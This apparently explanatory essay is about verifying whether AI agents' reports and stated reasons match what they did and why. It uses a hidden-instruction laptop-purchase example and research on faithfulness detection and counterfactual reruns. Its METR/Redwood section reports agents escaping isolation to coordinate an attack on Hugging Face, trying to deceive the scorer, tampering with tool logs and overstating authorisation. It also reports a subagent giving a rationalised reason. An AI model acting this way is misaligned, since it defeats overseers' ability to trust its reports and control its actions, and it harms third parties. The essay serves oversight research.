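| Messages | The subagent recommended A and gave the warranty as its reason | Whether it opened the quotes, and whether A really has the longest warranty |
| Tool logs and results | It opened all three quotes; A has the longest warranty and costs $3,000 more than B | Why the warranty outweighed the price |
| Private instructions | The prompt contained another possible cause | Whether that line affected the choice |
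| Reasoning trace | Sometimes, an explicit decision to follow the line | If the trace doesn't mention the line, whether it had an effect anyway |
| Activations | Whether the model represented the preference for A as it wrote | Whether that representation influenced the choice |
| The ability to rerun the agent | How often the choice changes when the line is missing | Whether the line decided the one purchase in question |

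The private instructions are probably the most useful addition for the effort involved, because they are short and suggest what to test. An inspector who has only the messages and the tool log has an accurate, sensible explanation and no particular reason to doubt it.

A reasoning trace that reads "my instructions favour A, so I'll choose A" is good evidence against the agent's stated reason. If the trace doesn't mention the instruction, that is only weak evidence that the instruction had no effect, because a model can follow such a simple instruction without writing about it. Activations can also leave the cause of a choice unclear. Agents that had given in to a majority often still represented the link to their old answer, but this did not show what had decided the new one.

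Running the agent again gives the most direct evidence, but the result is a rate. Suppose the subagent chooses A in 48 of 50 runs with the line and in 20 of 50 without it. By the same bound that researchers applied to medical diagnoses, at least

(0.96 − 0.40) / 0.96 ≈ 58%

of the choices of A made with the line owe something to it. The inspector still can't tell whether last Tuesday's order was one of them. A rerun also needs the same model and the same inputs. Suppliers change their quotes, so the inspector would have to replay the stored tool results, and the developer may have withdrawn the model.

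### Two senders, one message

In both versions of the laptop story, the subagent read the same quotes and sent the same message. In one version it chose A because of its instructions, and in the other it would have chosen A anyway because of the warranty. Any method that uses only the message, or only the message and the tool log, must give the same answer for both versions, so it must be wrong about one of them.

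The argument can also be put in terms of probability. Let *I* be the hypothesis that the instruction decided the choice, *N* the hypothesis that it did not, and *m* the message. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(*I* | *m*) / *P*(*N* | *m*) = [*P*(*I*) / *P*(*N*)] × [*P*(*m* | *I*) / *P*(*m* | *N*)].

The left side is the odds on *I* after reading the message, and the first bracket is the odds before reading it. If both kinds of sender are equally likely to write *m*, the second bracket equals one and the inspector learns nothing about the motive.

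A series of messages can be better evidence of a hidden instruction than a single message, provided subagents with the instruction sometimes behave differently from those without it. Suppose subagents with the instruction recommend A on every job, and those without it recommend A on half. One recommendation of A then doubles the odds that the instruction is present. Five in a row, on unrelated jobs, multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32, so an inspector who started with even odds would now be about 97% sure. An auditor might catch a biased human buyer in the same way, from the pattern of contracts.

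But the inspector would have to know how often an unbiased subagent would recommend A, and the messages don't include that information. If A made the best offer on all five jobs, an unbiased subagent would also have recommended it five times. To check the offers, the inspector would need the quotes, which are part of the private context.

The difference in motive may not matter in some situations. If both subagents would send the same message on every job, an orchestrator that relies only on their messages would place the same orders. Someone checking whether this order was sensible can look at the quotes and ignore the motive. But the motive matters for predicting the next order, because if A cuts its warranty to one year, one subagent will switch to another supplier and the other will keep recommending A, perhaps with a new reason.

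### Finding the step that went wrong

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can use a complete log of a failed multi-agent task to find the cause of the failure. The researchers collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. A step is a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and the models must identify the earliest such step.

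The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best result for finding the exact step was 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. The model was better at naming the agent when it was given the whole log at once, and better at finding the step when it went through the log one step at a time.

Later methods improved on these results, partly by having the model that read the log consider counterfactuals. In *Abduct, Act, Predict*, West, Weng and colleagues (2025) asked a model to infer why a step had gone wrong, propose a correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. This raised accuracy in identifying the exact faulty step from 16.7% to 47.5% on logs from automatically generated systems, and from 12.1% to 29.3% on logs from hand-built systems, which were more complex. *AgenTracer* (2025) actually replayed failed runs with corrected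 steps, and inserted faults into successful runs, to create training examples. A small model trained on them outperformed much larger commercial models.

All these figures date from 2025, and stronger models would probably score higher now. But the readers in these experiments had the record and still usually picked the wrong step, which casts doubt on Reid and colleagues' suggestion that better record-keeping is all that is needed to find an undetected decisive step.

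Finding the right step may also explain less than it seems to. Reid and colleagues describe an incident from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping organise an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents then took the file's existence as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

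By the counterfactual definition, o3's invention is the decisive error, because it came first and nothing would have gone wrong without it. That answer leaves out most of what an inspector would want to know. Sonnet could have reported that there was no list, and any of the others could have given more weight to what people were telling them. The file also spread the mistake without anyone sending a message about it, so someone who read only the chat would have missed part of the cause.

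Failure attribution also starts from a failure. If an order from A arrives on time, works well and costs $3,000 too much, people might never open the log. Even if someone did, finding which step went wrong is different from finding out why the subagent preferred A.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Nobody had designed the agents to work as a team,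 but they gave one another assignments, shared results and passed on notes when their time was running out. Many of their messages therefore served the same purposes as handoffs.

The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. Their main records were a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning trace. The board's 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, came to over 70,000 distinct messages and files. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and knew what task and rules the agents had been given.

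The investigators had everything in the table above down to the reasoning traces, which is much more than most outside inspectors could expect. They lacked the last two rows, since their records were text without activations and they could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them it had deactivated that model after the incident and barred its own researchers from using it. The investigators therefore couldn't remove a message from the board and rerun the same agents to see which still joined.

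### How the picture changed with more records

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts. By the second visit they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. When they traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, they realised that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI later estimated that these transcripts covered about 30% of it. For the third visit, OpenAI provided a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

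The investigators then repeated their check with another 100 messages. They found the exact action that had produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more. They could not match the last one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it, because parts of some transcripts were missing.

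The extra transcripts changed how the investigators understood the messages. At first they thought a recurring term on the board referred to a project phase, but it was the name of an agent, usually one of the main coordinators. Once they could trace almost any message to its author, they also became more confident that each name on the board usually belonged to a single agent. They learned only on the third visit that some of the tool records were unreliable. An inspector who had stopped after the second visit, or who had seen only the board, would have given a substantially different account.

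By joining the contexts together, the investigators could also see things that individual agents had missed. The agent that started the main board seemed to think that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, and did not fully recognise that the others had followed its example. The investigators needed more than one transcript to trace the origin of personal mailboxes, which two agents appear to have thought of separately, about five hours apart, before a later agent explicitly copied the idea from another agent's mailbox.

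### Where the records disagreed

The different kinds of record sometimes contradicted one another, and no kind was always the most reliable.

Some messages implied more than the sender had done. Late in the incident, agents began to sign important messages so that others could verify who had written them. Wijk and colleagues found an agent that considered in its trace whether to verify a signature, apparently decided not to, and carried out the request. It then posted that it had acted on signed authorisation. Other agents would reasonably have assumed that it had verified the signature, although the message was not exactly false.

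Many agents wrote in their reasoning traces that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. These doubts rarely changed what the agents did, although a few agents held back from particular actions and at least one decided not to take part. The traces were useful evidence that agents had recognised a problem, but they would have been a poor guide to what the agents did next.

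The tool logs were wrong in places because agents had interfered with the record of some tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The cases the investigators found were all small tests and easy to recognise, and agents sometimes commented on the results in their reasoning traces. The traces helped to correct the logs, although an inspector would normally trust the logs over an agent's report. The investigators looked for more extensive or subtle tampering and found none, but noted that successful tampering might leave no sign.

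The agents seemed much less interested in altering their reasoning traces, and a search for attempts to do so found none. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. One possibility they suggest is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their traces, so the models may have learned not to care whether anyone grades the traces. If so, the traces were informative partly because of OpenAI's training choice, and other developers' models might differ.

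Technical resets had erased parts of some agents' private transcripts, along with the agents' memory of those periods, but messages sent during them occasionally survived. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from such a gap. The same agent sent both, and it later noticed messages under its own name and wrote in its trace that it did not remember sending them.

### How the investigators inferred motive

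To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour. The readers labelled every motive they found in the reasoning, so one agent could have several.

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
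| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had been told to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The scorer was the program that graded the test. When the readers had to choose one main motive, they chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

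All of these are stated reasons, though they come from private traces and not from messages. The most common one has some independent support. Before the attack, much of the activity on the board was already about ways to deceive the scorer, and many agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible to solve as intended. One coordinator seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after it found nothing useful there, but its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

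Even if the agents' stated reasons were faithful, they rested on a mistaken belief that the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had reached their answers. OpenAI had not set up the scorer to do that.

Other causes may not have appeared in the traces. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they acted on requests from the board. An agent with such a tendency might join because others asked, and then write about what it hoped to find. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, but it found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinator, either directly or through other agents. That sample covers a different period and a different group from the 100 in the table, so the numbers are not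 comparable. Still, it suggests that other agents may have influenced more than the 25 whose reasoning mentioned an assignment.

The investigators could therefore establish who had written and read particular messages much more firmly than why the agents had acted on them. Better access to records had improved their findings about who wrote and read the messages on each visit, but they would have needed to run the agents again to learn more about why the agents acted.

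### The limits they state

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, often organised in large trees of subagents, and used about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could, but say they had to trust the agents to a substantial extent.

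That trust was sometimes misplaced. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had attached a harmless-looking description to a malicious change, and the summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second reader then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

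The same model had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but cannot rule out that it did. Their inspection had the same weakness they were investigating, because they received reports from agents whose full working they had no time to read.

Searches for rare behaviour were particularly uncertain. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human produced ten results, of which only three to six were genuine. The search for unreliable tool records missed at least one case the investigators already knew about. Finding nothing in such a search is therefore only modest evidence that the behaviour was absent.

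The investigators also depended on OpenAI, which supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. They say the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The copy of the board also didn't include the agents' communication through other channels, though the investigators believe this was a small share.

They think a careful human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' mistakes, but that the work would have been impossible in the time available without the agents. Both points depend on scale. If two agents were buying forty laptops, a person could read everything they wrote without needing an AI summary.

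## Ways to test messages and tie them to evidence

Most multi-agent systems produce more messages than a person can check, so developers need tests that software can run. The right test depends on the claim. Software can compare an agent's report of what it did with a record of what happened, but testing a stated reason requires changing the conditions and running the agent again.

### Comparing a report with the log

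Yang and colleagues, who found unsupported claims in over a third of coding agents' reports, also built FaithDetector, a tool to detect them. It gives an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, a complete report along with the conversation and tool records that preceded it. The model picks out the claims it can check, compares each with the records, and returns a verdict with the evidence. Its instructions draw on the kinds of error the researchers had already catalogued. For example, they tell it to check whether a test result belongs to the version the report names.

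As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They ran both methods on 419 reports and could score 2,356 claims from 409 of them. The published scores imply that only about a fifth of these claims were unfaithful, so a detector that approved everything would be right about 80% of the time. The researchers therefore used a measure called macro-F1. It starts from precision (*P*), the share of a detector's verdicts of one kind that are right, and recall (*R*), the share of the real cases of that kind that it finds. These combine into

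F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

which is low if either one is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for unfaithful claims and the F1 for faithful ones, so the rarer kind counts as much as the common one.

| | FaithDetector | Plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were right | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Unfaithful claims caught | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| F1, unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1, faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
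| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Most of the 13-point gain comes from unfaithful claims that the plain question missed. One report described a page as having "infinite scroll" when it loaded more items only after the user pressed a button, and only FaithDetector flagged the error. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file because nobody had looked at the file afterwards, although that installation normally creates it. The researchers judged the verdicts against their own labels, which they acknowledge may share errors with the detector.

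An orchestrator that receives only a subagent's final message could not run this check because it lacks the log, though the software around it often could.

### Attaching the records to the message

A receiver at another company usually can't open the sender's log. In the protocol from *PCM*, the independent signing service keeps a log that it can add to but not secretly alter, and the sender attaches the relevant entries to its message. Each entry comes with a short series of digital fingerprints, which the receiver uses to confirm that the entry belongs to the signed log. The check takes about a millisecond. A message with one claim grows from about half a kilobyte to between four and six kilobytes.

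The receiver's software marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim is unproven if it has no evidence or if the only matching record is the agent's own account of a result. It fails if its evidence is invalid or doesn't support it. The first version covers four claims: that a test command succeeded, that a named person approved a call, that the agent reached a web host, and that it wrote a particular file. Each has strict rules. Since an agent can write a test command that reports success even when the tests fail, the protocol accepts only plain commands from a fixed list. Approval of a $5 refund does not count as approval of a $50 one.

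The developer tested the protocol on 926 messages from real tool runs, 712 of which contained planted lies. The protocol rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. With ordinary A2A messages, whose content the receiver cannot check, all 712 got through. The protocol missed two of the four targets set beforehand: accepting no lies and proving at least 99% of honest claims. It proved 76 of 78 honest claims. In the other two cases, the agent really had reached a host, but the host replied that the page did not exist, and the software recorded this as a failure.

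All 10 accepted lies relied on genuine but outdated records. In five of them, the sender cited a passing test run from before a code change that broke the tests. An attached record proves that something happened, but not that the result still holds. It also can't prove that something did not happen, because the sender chooses which records to attach. The receiver also has to trust the signing service. The same developer designed the protocol and the lies, so the 1.4% acceptance rate is not a forecast for agents at work.

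With this protocol, the purchasing subagent could prove that it had contacted each supplier's website, but not that it had considered every cheaper offer. The recipient would also still have to trust that the subagent's stated reason, "because of its warranty," was true.

### Rerunning the agent without its reason

Suppose a developer tests that stated reason by storing the three laptop quotes and running the purchasing subagent 20 times under each of three conditions. The numbers are invented.

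| Line "favour supplier A" | A's three-year warranty | Runs that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 19 of 20 |
| Deleted | Present | 3 of 20 |
| Present | Deleted | 18 of 20 |

Deleting the instruction lowers the rate of choosing A from 95% to 15%. By the bound used earlier for medical diagnoses, when the instruction was present, at least 84% of the choices of A (0.80 / 0.95) depended on it. Deleting the warranty changes the choice in one run in 20. The message "A, because of its warranty" therefore cites a factor that made little difference and omits the one that usually determined the choice.

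The last row alone would not be enough to show this, because an agent with two good reasons to choose A might still choose it after losing one. The second row rules that out, because the subagent chose A in only three of those 20 runs, even though the warranty was there in all of them.

One practical advantage of the warranty test is that an orchestrator can run it without knowing about the hidden instruction. If the orchestrator supplies the quotes itself, it could shorten A's warranty and send the job out again. If the subagent still recommended A, the orchestrator would have good reason to doubt the message, but it wouldn't know what actually caused the recommendation.

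A variant of the test measures how much a message would mislead its reader. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a second model receives a question, the first model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the first model's answer to a changed question. A reader who believed the purchasing message would predict that the subagent drops A once the warranty is gone, and would be wrong in 18 of 20 runs.

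### Where the test can go wrong

Agents don't always make the same choice twice. If the developer had run the subagent once with the instruction and once without it, they would have had about one chance in seven (0.95 × 0.15) of seeing A both times and concluding that the instruction did nothing. Twenty runs are enough to establish the instruction's effect, which a standard 95% interval puts between 52 and 91 percentage points. The warranty can't be ruled out after twenty runs, because the interval for its effect runs from about −15 to 26 points. It could still matter in a fifth of purchases.

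In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single reasoning trace is not enough evidence for the same reason. They cut a trace at a chosen point and let the model continue from there many times. In test scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail, sentences about its own survival had little effect on whether it did, even though they read like a motive. They also found that an unmentioned hint influences a trace gradually, and that the influence remains if they remove the hint partway through. The developer should therefore restart the subagent from the beginning, because deleting the instruction but keeping a half-written trace would leave some of the instruction's effect in place.

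Factors can also interact. Suppose the hidden line said "favour supplier A if its offer is better in some respect". The subagent would then need both the instruction and the warranty to choose A, and deleting either one would change its choice. Each factor would appear to explain nearly everything. To detect this, the developer needs a fourth condition with both deleted. If *p* is the rate at which the subagent chooses A, the interaction is

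(*p* with both − *p* with warranty only) − (*p* with instruction only − *p* with neither).

In the invented data, this is 0.80 − (0.90 − *p* with neither factor), which would be zero if the subagent chose A in 2 of 20 runs with both factors removed. Each additional factor doubles the number of conditions to run.

The test covers only the factors that someone thought to change. If the subagent tended to pick whichever quote came first in the folder, and A's came first, it might choose A in 19 of 20 runs under every condition. The developer would learn that neither the instruction nor the warranty mattered much, but not what did. Shuffling the files would reveal the cause, but only if the developer thought to try it.

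Finally, an edit may affect the choice for reasons unrelated to its content. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked models to choose among candidates with short profiles, then to name one they had ruled out and say what its profile lacked. Rastogi added the missing fact to that profile and asked the models to choose again. As controls, Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, and also tried both sentences on a candidate the model had not mentioned.

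The results were mixed. With three models and four candidates, the missing fact moved the choice to the rival more often than the irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. With three other models, or with six candidates, the difference was not statistically significant. The strongest result was that, with six candidates, the same irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when it was in the named rival's profile than when it was in the unmentioned candidate's. Some apparent responses to a reason may therefore be responses to where the text was edited, whatever the edit said. In the laptop test, the developer should swap the instruction for a harmless line of the same length, not just delete it.

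Automated scoring adds its own errors. One of Rastogi's early rules for reading the model's choice returned the option the model had just rejected in 17.1% of the responses that could be judged. If uncorrected, this error would have produced six significant results instead of four.

### Writing messages that others can check

These tests are easier to run if the message states each claim separately. Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of success should state what it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and what remains unverified. In one of their cases, an agent tested a software plugin with a stand-in for the real program and told the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting instead that the test with the stand-in passed and that startup in the real program "remains to be checked". An agent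 taking over the work would then know to check that first.

For the laptops, a message along these lines might have four fields.

| Field | Content | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Supplier A, $41,000 | Compare it with A's quote |
| Evidence | All three quotes, with their log entries | Compare them with the log |
| Reason | A has the longest warranty | Check the fact in the quotes; rerun the agent to test the cause |
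| Doubt | A costs $3,000 more than B; repair costs unknown | Look up repair costs, or ask again |

Software can reject a message with an empty field, whereas an orchestrator reading a paragraph can easily miss that a doubt was left out. The software can't stop the subagent from filling the reason field with a rationalisation. Within one company, though, it could copy the subagent's standing instructions into a fifth field, so that the orchestrator would see "favour supplier A" whether or not the subagent mentioned it. That seems an easy improvement, although suppliers and customers would hardly agree to show each other their agents' instructions.

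Yang and colleagues have not tested whether their format improves receivers' decisions. They point out that penalising only false claims will encourage agents to say less. They suggest scoring three accounts of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious, to check that the accurate one ranks highest.

The receiver's verdict also needs separate parts. Zhang and Wu showed that a verifier caught many faults it had otherwise missed when it judged the answer and its rationale separately. Their verifier also gave an overall verdict, which matched its verdict on the rationale almost exactly. An orchestrator that received only the overall verdict might discard a good recommendation and have the work redone when only the rationale needed correcting.

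### Passing on the whole trace

The sender could also forward its full reasoning trace, which sometimes includes the real reason.

If ten subagents each sent a full trace of 20,000 tokens, the orchestrator would have 200,000 tokens to read, which would defeat much of the purpose of dividing the work. It is more practical to send a short message with a link to the stored trace, and to open the trace only when a decision is important or looks odd.

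A trace is most informative when the agent acts on it. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested whether agents did so when deciding which log files to move. The researchers made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one file was locked, then gave the agent the reasoning it had written for the other prompt. With its own reasoning for each prompt, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never moved the locked one. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. When the reasoning stayed the same and only the history changed, the action changed in at most two pairs. This small model followed its trace even when the rest of the prompt contradicted it.

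Anyone who has the trace and can run the agent can do a similar test on a single step. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and lets the agent continue from there. If the purchasing subagent's trace says that A has the longest warranty, the developer could change "longest" to "shortest" and see whether the subagent still buys from A.

But a trace can cause the action and still omit what influenced it, as the hint tests on single models showed. If the subagent's trace discusses warranties at length and never mentions the instruction, forwarding it would give the orchestrator a longer and more convincing version of the same incomplete explanation.

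### Auditing before the agent commits

The sender can also check its own reasoning before it acts. *Verify Before You Commit* presents a method called SAVER, in which a model writes four lines of reasoning in different styles, such as starting from its assumptions or from the evidence. SAVER selects two that differ in structure and audits each step for six kinds of fault, including circular arguments and conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. It rewrites only the faulty steps and repeats the audit, up to ten times, before the agent acts or saves anything to memory. In one case, the audit flagged a model's guess that an arena's capacity was 3,700, and the model replaced it with a figure from a source it could cite.

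SAVER, tested with Llama-3.1-8B on a set of questions that require several facts, reduced the share of unsupported steps from 27.36% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting to 9.12%. The share of traces with no detected fault rose from 24.89% to 81.36%. The audit had almost no effect on how often answers exactly matched the reference, which was 43.7% of the time with the full method and 43.8% without the audit.

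The improvement in the traces may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers scored every method with the same auditing procedure that SAVER uses to correct itself. A model that revises its work until it passes an audit will do well on that audit. The repeated checks also use more computing than a single pass, and the researchers say these checks may be unnecessary for simple tasks.

SAVER counts a step as faithful if the available evidence supports it, whatever led the model to write it. Such an audit could make a rationalisation harder to spot. If the subagent's first draft said "A seems the safe choice", the audit might flag that as unsupported and have the model replace it with a point about the warranty. Every step would then have evidence behind it, but the original hunch might still have decided the purchase.
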